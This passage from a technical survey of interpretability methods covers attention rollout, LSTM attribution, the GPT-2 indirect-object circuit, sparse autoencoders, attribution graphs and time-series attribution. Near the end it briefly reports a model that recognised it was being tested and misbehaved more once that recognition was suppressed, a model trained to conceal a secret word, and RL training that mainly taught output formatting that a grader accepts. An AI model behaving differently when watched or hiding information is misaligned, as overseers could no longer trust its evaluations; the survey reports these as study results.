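R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

where I is the table in which each token keeps only itself. Take two tokens, of which the first can attend only to itself, while the second gives the first a weight of 0.8 in both layers. Halving makes that 0.4, and leaves 0.6 for the second token's own position. After two layers the first token's share at the second position is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

Rollout's equal split between attention and the residual stream is a convention, and the true balance depends on the lengths of the vectors. Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers and gives the same scores whichever output is being explained. Norm-based scores ignore direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other out both receive high scores. RETAIN's contributions avoid that problem because they include the output weights and keep their sign, but the method does not apply directly to a deep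 transformer, which transforms the sum again in every later layer.

Gradients can link attention weights to a particular output. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient-weighted attention on hospital records in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. It beat each of five other methods in most comparisons, but they did not test raw attention weights.

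### Changing attention in language models

The early experiments were mostly on text classifiers with a single attention layer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers studying transformers have increasingly moved from looking at attention patterns to intervening on attention heads.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, ran a direct test on small language models of 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They studied articles, prepositions and punctuation, which may help a model keep track of context. In OPT-1.3B, one of the models, replacing the prepositions before a word hurt the model's prediction of that word more than replacing the same number of content words, at 16 of the 21 distances tested. If these tokens matter through the attention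 they receive, giving them more attention should help.

Dangal and Shakya therefore added a constant to the scores of all such tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. They found that this raised attention to those tokens by 16 to 24 percent in the models they checked. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, and seemed to get worse in the larger LLaMA model. In OPT-1.3B, they changed in both directions, with a net effect near zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

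The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Each LLaMA result rests on only two random seeds. The experiments confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, but the missing benefit concerned tokens 40 to 90 positions back. Pushing every head equally could also help some heads and harm others. Still, the result fits older findings that changing how much attention something gets need not change what the model does with it. Later layers matter too. In one video transformer, *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) found almost no correlation between a head's importance and how much removing it changed the vectors directly after the attention step.

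An attention map reliably records the proportions in which one head mixed its inputs, and it is a reasonable basis for guessing which inputs mattered. This should hold for patches of a heart-rate recording or blocks of video as much as for words, because the gap between an input's attention weight and its influence on the output comes from the architecture. Showing that an input drove the output, or that the model ignored it, requires an intervention.

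## How are the insides of language models taken apart?

Attention weights describe one step of a network's computation. Before transformers, when most language models were LSTMs, researchers tried to explain the other steps, starting with single cells.

### Cells that track quotation marks

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured each character by the value of one cell. One cell was active inside quotations. Another started each line at a high value and fell with each character until the line ended, so it worked as a counter. Others responded to comments in the code or to the depth of its indentation. The quotation cell stayed active for about 230 characters, although training had passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy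 and colleagues suggest that the network learned the pattern on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) points out that most cells had no readable pattern, and that it was unclear how the readable ones combined to produce a prediction. The colouring also shows only that a cell's value correlates with quotations, not that the network needs that cell to predict the closing mark.

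### Erasing words and following relevance

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured how much a model loses when one word disappears. Write S for −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and S₋w for the same quantity after erasing word w. The importance of w is the average over all sentences containing it of

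(S₋w − S) / S

Li and colleagues' printed formula reverses the subtraction, but their published scores match the order used here. If erasing a word lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, S rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the importance is 5.6. In a sentiment classifier built on a bidirectional LSTM, "wonderful" scored 9.5, against 0.7 in a simple recurrent network. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's gates. But part of it may just reflect differences in confidence, because a fall from 0.99 to 0.5 would score 68. Negative scores helped find mistakes. In the negative review "i should be enjoying this", erasing "enjoying" improved the prediction.

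Relevance propagation deletes nothing, but its usual rule of sharing relevance in proportion to contributions works only for sums, and an LSTM also multiplies. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, gave all the relevance to the value and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already affected the size of the result, and therefore how much relevance comes back to that point.

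With this rule, the relevance of "n't" depended on what followed. In explanations of the class "very negative", "n't" counted against that class before "waste" and in favour of it before "worth". Arras and colleagues also deleted words from sentences the model had misclassified, starting with those that relevance propagation marked as most opposed to the right answer. Accuracy recovered faster than with random deletions. Deleting the words with the lowest gradient scores worked worse than random. But the rule gives gates no relevance by convention, so a word that acts mainly by closing a gate gets no relevance for doing so.

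### "Not good"

None of these scores shows how two words combine. Contextual decomposition, the method of Murdoch and colleagues, splits the LSTM's hidden state at every step into

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

where β comes from a chosen phrase alone and γ from everything that involves other words. After the last word, the output weights turn β into a score for the phrase. To carry the split through a nonlinear function, the method averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive. For two inputs to the function tanh, the share of the first is

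L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

Inputs of 2 and −1 receive shares of 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76. Once each gate is written as a sum of such shares, multiplying the gates out gives a sum of products. Products whose terms all come from the phrase go to β, and products that mix the phrase with other words go to γ.

For "not good", the calculation runs three times. When the phrase is just "good", every product of "not" and "good" lands in γ. When the phrase is "not good", those products land in β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" scores +2, "not" scores −0.5 and the whole phrase −1.5. The interaction is then

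−1.5 − 2 − (−0.5) = −3

so most of the negative meaning comes from the combination and not from either word. Across a set of film reviews, Murdoch and colleagues found that these interaction scores clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from phrases such as "isn't very interesting". In "used to be my favorite", theirs was the only one of five methods to score "favorite" as positive.

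These tests mostly check whether the scores agree with what the words mean to people, which is evidence of plausibility and only indirectly of faithfulness. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) explains that the method can only approximate a word's effect because the contributions interact nonlinearly. This form of contextual decomposition also depends on the LSTM's gates, and it lost most of its use when transformers replaced LSTMs.

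### Tracing one circuit backwards

Transformers are easier to intervene on because each head adds its own term to the residual stream. The best-known example is indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary" after John's name has appeared twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. The measure was the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favor of "Mary".

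Their main tool was a refined form of activation patching. They copied a head's output along one route through the network at a time to see which routes carried information about the names. The copied outputs came from versions of the sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. By patching the direct route from each head to the output, they found three late heads that favour the right name. On average, these heads place 59 percent of their attention on "Mary". The researchers suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and checked by passing various names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

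Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with vectors at earlier positions. By patching the routes into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in earlier layers, which attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". When they patched all four, the name movers shifted attention towards the first "John", so the four heads normally steer attention away from the repeated name.

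Four earlier heads detect the repetition. At the second "John", two of them attend to the first "John" and the other two attend to the word after it. They mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name. Patching in outputs from sentences with different positions removed almost as much of the score difference as patching the four later heads. Patching in a different name at the same position had little effect.

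The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and copies the other to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with random names, and the model kept 87 percent of the original score difference.

Other tests went less well. Removing all three name movers at once lowered the score difference by only 5 percent, because backup heads that normally do something else took over the copying. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. They found mismatches of up to 87 percent of the original score difference, so the circuit is incomplete. They did not analyse the feed-forward layers, although the model cannot do the task when all but the first are removed.

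The circuit did lead to the prediction that, if the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding another "John" instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

### The same task in other models

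GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current models. A circuit found in it is most valuable if larger models do the task in a similar way. In their overview, Sawant and Krejčí treat this similarity as a founding assumption of the field and write that understanding large language models would be practically hopeless if similar networks did not form similar circuits.

The assumption looks doubtful at the level of attention heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took pairs of sentences with different correct names and copied the outputs of a set of heads, at the last word, from one sentence into the other. A set is sufficient if the model then usually gives the answer to the sentence the outputs came from. They tried all 16,384 combinations of 14 candidate heads. GPT-2 small needed three heads at a success threshold of 90 percent,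 while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, needed two. Among ten training runs of another model, one with 99 percent accuracy on the task used a single head, and one with 97 percent used five.

These numbers are consistent with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, because three heads can be enough to carry the answer at the end even if many others help compute it.

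Models look more alike when researchers look for directions in the activations instead of particular heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined the task in three sizes of GPT-2 and in versions of LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In all six, intervening on a limited set of directions reversed the answer. The location of these directions differed somewhat between models. In GPT-2 small, removing the relevant directions at the second "John" reduced performance to about chance, but the other five models mostly kept the ability until the researchers also removed directions at the end of the sentence.

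Simple claims about circuits can also be tested on larger models. He and colleagues examined 223 claims about seven models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, such as the claim that a certain number of heads is enough to recall a fact, and certified 220 of them within a set error rate. When a claim was false but close to the threshold, estimates from only 100 prompts wrongly supported it 38 percent of the time. Certifying such a claim establishes which heads are enough, which is much less than the step-by-step account that exists for GPT-2 small.

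### Sparse autoencoders

Patching tells researchers which part of a network matters, but a head or a layer may carry many kinds of information at once. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder takes an activation x, a list of d numbers from the residual stream, and computes a longer list z with one number for each feature. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from z:

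z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The W's and b's are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the activation space, so x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the sum of the feature activations. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use all of its features at once, and few of them would be interpretable individually.

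The penalty has a side effect. Suppose a single feature of length 1 should be active at 3 and λ is 1. The loss is then (3 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 2.5, so the autoencoder reports a weaker activation than the right one. Gao and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the k largest values and setting the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses directly how many features may be active.

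Large dictionaries tend to fill with "dead" features, which never activate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90 percent of features were dead when no countermeasures were used. Their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on activations from GPT-4, used countermeasures and had only 7 percent dead features. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by storing one item for each, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it, so perfect reconstruction is not the goal.

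Nobody can read through 16 million features, so another language model labels them. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a common procedure, which works for neurons as well as features. The labelling model reads the passages that activate a unit most strongly and writes a description. It then receives 20 new passages, half of which activate the unit, and has to identify those using only the description. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

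A label can score well even when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it covers every passage in which the feature is active, and the test contains too few other uses of the word to reveal the mistake.

### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point. A transcoder describes what a component does. It takes the input x of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output:

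ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Korznikov and colleagues compared a transcoder with an autoencoder in a case where they knew the correct features. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons to be active at once in each feed-forward layer, so that the neurons were readable. The transcoder's features matched the true neurons' output directions with an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's, where 1 is a perfect match. Both had the advantage of a dictionary of exactly the right size, which isn't possible to arrange for an ordinary model.

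Attribution graphs use transcoders to trace a computation from feature to feature. The researcher replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders and holds the attention weights at the values they had for the prompt. The influence of one active feature on a later one is then its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, so a feature with activation 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1.5. Extra nodes in the graph represent what the transcoders fail to reproduce. After removing the weak connections, the researcher groups related features and tests the result by changing features in the original model.

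Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city, and both groups feed features that favour the word "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, the state, which the prompt doesn't name.

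Holding the attention weights fixed leaves a large gap. These graphs don't explain why certain heads attend to "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, which is the interesting part of that example. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Objections to features

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies. Like Madsen and colleagues, they warn that a feature can be useful even if the model does not rely on it.

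Some of the activation always remains unexplained, and the missing part can matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Yet the same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on the customary measure. That measure compares the damage with that of setting all the activations to zero, which is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well.

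The remainder also distorts experiments. If a researcher changes a feature and passes the rebuilt activation to the next layer, the effect includes the damage from the reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing the original activation instead:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here h is the original activation, D is the decoder matrix, and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the change. Switching off a feature with activation 5 means subtracting five times its direction from h and leaving the rest of h unchanged. This solves the problem for experiments on single features, but the contents of the remainder are still unexplained.

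Features have also not reliably outperformed simpler methods. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the natural comparison is a probe trained on the original activations. Some studies found that classifiers built on features did better, but the result depends on the type of probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the apparent advantage shrank once the probes could also combine information from all the tokens.

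Autoencoder features can be much less effective than ordinary activations for changing a model's behaviour. In a test of steering an eight-billion-parameter Llama model towards a chosen language, adding a direction computed from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while the version based on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the features may not account for the whole difference. One argument for autoencoders is that they can reveal something unexpected, whereas a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues largely agree, and advise starting with a probe when the target is known and keeping autoencoders for exploration.

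A more basic problem with the automatic labels is that, in tests described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, features from networks with random weights received label scores similar to those from trained networks. This can happen because even an untrained network gives different words different activations, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. The scores still carry some information, since in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, readable neurons scored 0.87 and those of an ordinary network of equal quality scored 0.61. But a high average score does not prove that the features reflect something the model learned. Labels are more convincing when they also pass a test on near misses, such as "bus stop" for the feature that responds to "don't stop".

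### Unstated assumptions

Interventions that test what a model uses rest on assumptions. Patching assumes, among other things, that the copied activations don't open a pathway the model would not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and colleagues in which this assumption fails. The patched direction combines one part that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but is normally inactive. The patch changes the answer as predicted, but through a pathway that is normally inactive.

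Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers should state such assumptions openly, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. None of the ten well-known papers they examined had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a good test score, such as the 87 percent for the circuit in GPT-2 small, as if it established the cause.

Lin and Liu's argument is stronger than their count, because they chose the papers by hand and only one person classified them. Two people later classified 30 papers, but only from titles and abstracts, which would not include a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu also say Wang and colleagues' circuit has 10 heads, when it has 26. Six of the ten papers, including Wang and colleagues', did discuss their assumptions in part. These problems don't weaken the idle route example, which shows that a successful patch can point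 to the wrong mechanism. He and colleagues' certificates don't remove that danger, because they only control the error from testing too few prompts.

### Tools and uses

Most outside researchers work on models whose weights are public. Sawant and Krejčí describe TransformerLens, a free library for recording and replacing activations, and Gao and colleagues released autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) provides autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Researchers who use these collections don't have to train their own dictionaries, but their analyses will miss whatever the released dictionaries miss.

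A newer approach does not use a dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. In one test, the answers revealed a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. Fluent answers are easy to believe, but they need the same checks by intervention as any other explanation.

Features can also show what training changes. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a model of 1.5 billion parameters as it learned through rewards to solve mathematical problems. They trained one autoencoder on activations from all stages together, because separate autoencoders for each stage would have numbered their features differently. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned layout, such as the start of a new step or the edge of a formula.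 When the researchers added these features' directions to the original model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 19 percent, about the level that training had reached. The share of correct answers regardless of format changed much less. Short training had therefore mainly taught the model to present answers in a form the grader accepted. After much longer training, its reasoning did improve somewhat.

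Laboratories can apply the same tools to their own unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes tests done before release, reports that the model often recognised that it was being tested. It might have behaved well for that reason, and its behaviour alone could not show whether it had. The researchers found internal representations linked to this recognition and suppressed them. In some of the tests, the model then misbehaved more often. This practical result did not require a full account of how the model works. No one has published an account of a large commercial model as detailed as the one for GPT-2 small.

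## Which attribution methods work on time series?

Researchers who explain time-series models have mostly used attribution rather than analyzing the network's internals. Most of their methods come from work on images and text and are poorly suited to measurements. For example, an intensive care record with 48 hourly readings for each of 10 vital signs has 480 cells, and an attribution method must score every one.

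A clinician learns little from a high score for the heart rate at hour 30, because the model may have responded to its level, its rise since hour 29 or a pattern over half a day. The readings at hours 29 and 31 are probably almost the same, so the model could have used them instead. The method also has to identify both the hour and the vital sign correctly. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) gives the example of a model that recommends selling a share just after its price peaks. The model needs three consecutive prices to recognise a peak.

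### No value means "absent"

Many methods test a cell by replacing its value, but a time series has no neutral replacement value. Suppose a simple model's risk score is the heart rate at hour 30 minus the heart rate at hour 29. A patient's heart rate is 116 at hour 29 and 118 at hour 30, so the score is 2. The patient's average heart rate over the 48 hours is 85.

| Replacement for the 118 at hour 30 | New score | What the researcher is asking |
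|---|---|---|
| Zero | −116 | What if the heart had stopped? |
| The last value, 116 | 0 | What if nothing had changed since the hour before? |
| The patient's average, 85 | −31 | What if this hour had been typical of the stay? |

All three answers are correct, but they make the same cell look decisive, trivial or fairly important. Using the average, although it seems safest, creates a drop of 31 beats in one hour, which may not occur in the training data. Developers also often rescale each vital sign so that its average across patients is zero, and a cell set to zero then represents an average heart rate instead of no heartbeat.

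### Two methods borrowed from images

Class activation maps avoid replacements altogether. They suit convolutional networks, which slide filters along the series. Filter k has an activation Aₖ(t) at each hour t. The network averages each filter's activations over all T hours and computes the score for class c as a weighted sum of the averages:

score_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖ,c · (1/T) Σₜ Aₖ(t)

Changing the order of the sums gives every hour its own share:

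score_c = b_c + (1/T) Σₜ M_c(t), where M_c(t) = Σₖ wₖ,c Aₖ(t)

If two filters have activations of 3 and 1 at hour 30 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the map's value there is 0.5. The split is exact, but only for networks that end in this averaging step. The map shows when something mattered but not which vital sign it was, because the filters have already mixed the vital signs together. The timing is also imprecise. With three layers of five-hour filters, the activation at hour 30 depends on 13 hours of data.

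Integrated gradients works on any differentiable network and scores every cell. For vital sign i at hour t, with baseline x′, the score is

IGₜ,ᵢ = (xₜ,ᵢ − x′ₜ,ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₜ,ᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the heart-rate example, the derivative is 1 for hour 30 and −1 for hour 29. An all-zero baseline therefore gives scores of 118 and −116. A baseline of 85 at both hours gives 33 and −31, and a baseline of 116 gives 2 and 0. Each pair adds up to 2, so completeness cannot show which baseline is right.

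Recent papers reflect this uncertainty in their choice of baseline. *CardioLoom* (2026), which describes a foundation model for electrocardiograms, uses an all-zero recording and checks that the attributions add up to the change in the score. This check confirms that the integral is accurate, but not that a flat line is a sensible baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) tries both zeros and random noise as baselines for a model that detects depression from brain recordings.

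Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, point out another difficulty with the zero baseline. Along the path, the whole series shrinks in proportion, so that halfway the readings of 116 and 118 have become 58 and 59. The rises and falls keep their pattern throughout, and the method never tests what happens when the pattern breaks. The shrunken series may also be unlike anything in the training data. Their variant keeps randomly chosen stretches at their real values and shrinks only the rest:

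z(α) = α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

Here M is 1 for the cells that shrink and 0 for those that stay the same, and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. Using a new M at each step of the path keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary integrated gradients.

### The benchmark that showed the problem

With real patient data, nobody knows which cells a method should highlight. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues therefore generated data with the information in known places for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). Each series had 50 variables and 50 time steps of background, such as random noise or a noisy sine wave. In most layouts, they added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Some blocks filled more than 35 percent of the table and others less than 5 percent, and some changed position from one series to the next. They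 combined ten layouts with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets.

Ismail and colleagues trained two kinds of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported on models that were more than 95 percent accurate. They compared ten attribution methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and several based on replacement, with a random ranking. Because they had generated the background themselves, they could replace high-scoring cells with fresh background, which is impossible with data from a real patient.

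Most combinations of model and method did badly. They often found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable at those steps as important. In the hospital record, this would mean finding hour 30 and highlighting all 10 vital signs when only blood pressure mattered. For the LSTM, deleting the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy about as much as deleting cells in random order. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method.

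The maps were much better when a convolutional network treated the whole table as an image, or when the researchers rearranged the data into a single long variable. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when time and variables form separate axes, though they do not establish the mathematical reason. Their data is an imperfect test because a model may need only some of the informative cells, so a method that leaves some out may be describing the model correctly. Highlighting variables that contain only noise is still an error.

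Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, separates the two questions. Let R(X) be the map from any existing method. The researcher first blanks a whole time step t and adds up how much the map changes over all cells, then does the same for a single variable i at that step:

Δₜ = Σ |R(X) − R(X without step t)|

Δᵢ = Σ |R(X) − R(X without variable i at step t)|

The cell's final score is Δₜ × Δᵢ. For the temporal convolutional network, this scoring raised the area under the precision-recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. A perfect method would score 1. The procedure takes a lot of computation. A full analysis of the 480-cell record needs 529 maps, although skipping the unimportant hours reduces that number. The procedure blanks a cell by setting it to zero, so the choice of replacement matters here too.

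*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) reports a similar division in a comparison on financial data: integrated gradients was better at finding when a decisive event happened, while shuffling a variable's values was better at finding which variable drove the prediction.

### Learned masks

Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, looks for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the prediction. It gives each cell a mask value m between 0 and 1 and blends the reading with a replacement:

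x̃ₜ,ᵢ = mₜ,ᵢ xₜ,ᵢ + (1 − mₜ,ᵢ) μₜ,ᵢ

In one version, μ is the average of the same vital sign over the surrounding hours. If the heart rate is 118, the local average 110 and the mask value 0.25, the model receives 112. The method then adjusts all the mask values together to minimise

error(f(X̃), f(X)) + λₐ ‖sort(M) − rₐ‖² + λ_c Σ |mₜ₊₁,ᵢ − mₜ,ᵢ|

The first term keeps the prediction close to the original. The second compares the sorted mask values with a target list rₐ. If the mask should keep 10 percent of the 480 cells, the list has 432 zeros followed by 48 ones, which also pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. The last term discourages mask values that jump back and forth from hour to hour. The researcher can repeat the search with different percentages and keep the smallest set of cells that preserves the prediction well enough.

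A local average removes spikes but keeps the general level. If a heart rate stays at 140 for two days, its local average is also 140, so replacing the readings with that average changes nothing. Dynamask would then give those readings low scores even if the steady 140 caused an alarm.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on synthetic series in which one of three variables mattered at each step. Dynamask marked 32 percent of the cells as important, close to the correct third, while integrated gradients marked 87 percent. The two methods were closer in how well they ranked the cells, with areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 for Dynamask and 0.79 for integrated gradients, so much of Dynamask's advantage came from its clear cut-off between important and unimportant cells.

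Later methods mainly changed the replacement. Extrmask, from *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023), trains a neural network to produce it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, object that blurred or learned replacements can stay so close to the original that they still carry its information, while zeros and averages can produce unrealistic shapes. Their method, ContraLSP, trains the replacement φ(x) to resemble a group of dissimilar series. The training loss is

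max(0, D⁻ − D⁺ − b) + ‖φ(x)‖₁

where D⁻ is the replacement's average distance from the dissimilar group, D⁺ its distance from the similar one and b a margin. Noise added to the mask values during training pushes them towards 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues report better results than with Dynamask or Extrmask, including on synthetic data where they knew the important cells.

Dynamask has to run a new search for every patient. TimeX trains a second network once, and that network then produces a mask for any new series. Its training has two aims: predictions from the masked series should match the original model's, and series that the original model represents as similar should stay similar. *TimeX++* (2024) keeps the first aim and rewards compact masks without gaps. In outline, it minimises

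JS(f(x̃), f(x)) + α · size(M) + β · Σ |mₜ₊₁ − mₜ|

where JS measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities. The two versions scored almost the same in the comparisons in *TimeSAE* (2026).

Jang and colleagues doubt that these methods are as far ahead as their published results suggest. The usual test deletes all the top-ranked cells at once and measures the change in the prediction. If one cell raises the predicted risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, deleting both may change nothing, although both mattered. The test therefore favours methods that select cells pushing in the same direction. Jang and colleagues instead delete cells one at a time and add up the size of every change:

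CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

where F gives the class probabilities and xₖ is the series after k deletions. On the prediction of deaths in intensive care, integrated gradients scored 0.342, Extrmask 0.204, TimeX++ 0.027 and ContraLSP 0.013. Their own variant reached 0.366.

The new measure has its own bias, because it depends on the exact order of the cells, and a mask made mostly of zeros and ones gives most of the cells it selects the same score. It also doesn't test whether the selected cells are enough to preserve the prediction, which is what masks are for. Still, ties alone can't easily explain a gap of more than tenfold, so integrated gradients is a serious competitor to methods designed for time series.

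### Shapley values over windows

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who produced it together. Here the players are parts of the input. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 given neither heart rate nor blood pressure, 0.20 given heart rate alone, 0.16 given blood pressure alone and 0.40 given both. Heart rate adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.17. The value for blood pressure is 0.13, and the two values sum to the whole rise of 0.30.

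With 480 cells as players, the value of a single cell is a sum of 2⁴⁷⁹ terms, about 10¹⁴⁴. Kernel SHAP, the usual approximation, samples a small number of combinations. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, in *WindowSHAP*, point out a second problem, which is that neighbouring readings share the credit for what they have in common. An important rise in heart rate can then appear as many tiny scores. Their method makes each player a window of several hours of one vital sign. If Ω is the set of all windows, the value of window ω is

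φ_ω = Σ_S [ |S|! (|Ω| − |S| − 1)! / |Ω|! ] · [v(S ∪ {ω}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of windows that leaves out ω, and v(S) is the expected prediction when the model knows only the windows in S. Windows of 12 hours reduce the 480 players to 40. An exact calculation would still need about 550 billion terms for each window, so the method still relies on sampling, but it needs far fewer samples. On records of 120 hours, merging every 10 hours cut computing time by 80 percent compared with Kernel SHAP.

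Fixed windows can cut an event in two. Nayebi and colleagues therefore also offer a sliding version, which averages over overlapping windows, and a dynamic version, which starts with one long window and repeatedly halves any window whose value exceeds a threshold. The dynamic version can miss an event if a rise in risk in one half of a window cancels a fall in the other, because the window's value is then near zero and it is not split.

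Even with windows, we still have to choose which values v(S) uses for the hidden hours. Averaging over the data can mislead when series differ in scale. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (Zhao and Ma, 2025) shows this with sales figures. If the average forecast is 1,000 items and a small department's forecast is 50, the contributions must add up to −950, and they mostly reflect the department's small size. Rescaling each series by its own average and spread removes this effect.

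*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer to forecast with parts of its input hidden. The method can then remove a group of inputs by blocking attention to it instead of replacing its values. Explaining one forecast of German electricity demand took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard SHAP method on an ordinary transformer, and the forecast error was only about 1 percent higher. This is probably the cleanest way to remove inputs, but it requires a model trained for the purpose, and training takes much longer.

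### Scoring frequencies instead of hours

Sometimes no set of time points explains a model's prediction well. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand that separates slow waves of about 1 cycle per second from faster ones of about 4. Integrated gradients over time highlighted points at regular intervals along the wave, which explained little. Integrated gradients over frequencies highlighted only the 1-cycle component for the slow wave and only the 4-cycle component for the fast one, which matches how the network's filters work.

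The method rewrites the signal x as components z = T(x), for example with a Fourier transform, and follows the path from baseline to input in terms of those components:

IGᵢ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[∂f(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ · (zᵢ − z′ᵢ)] dα

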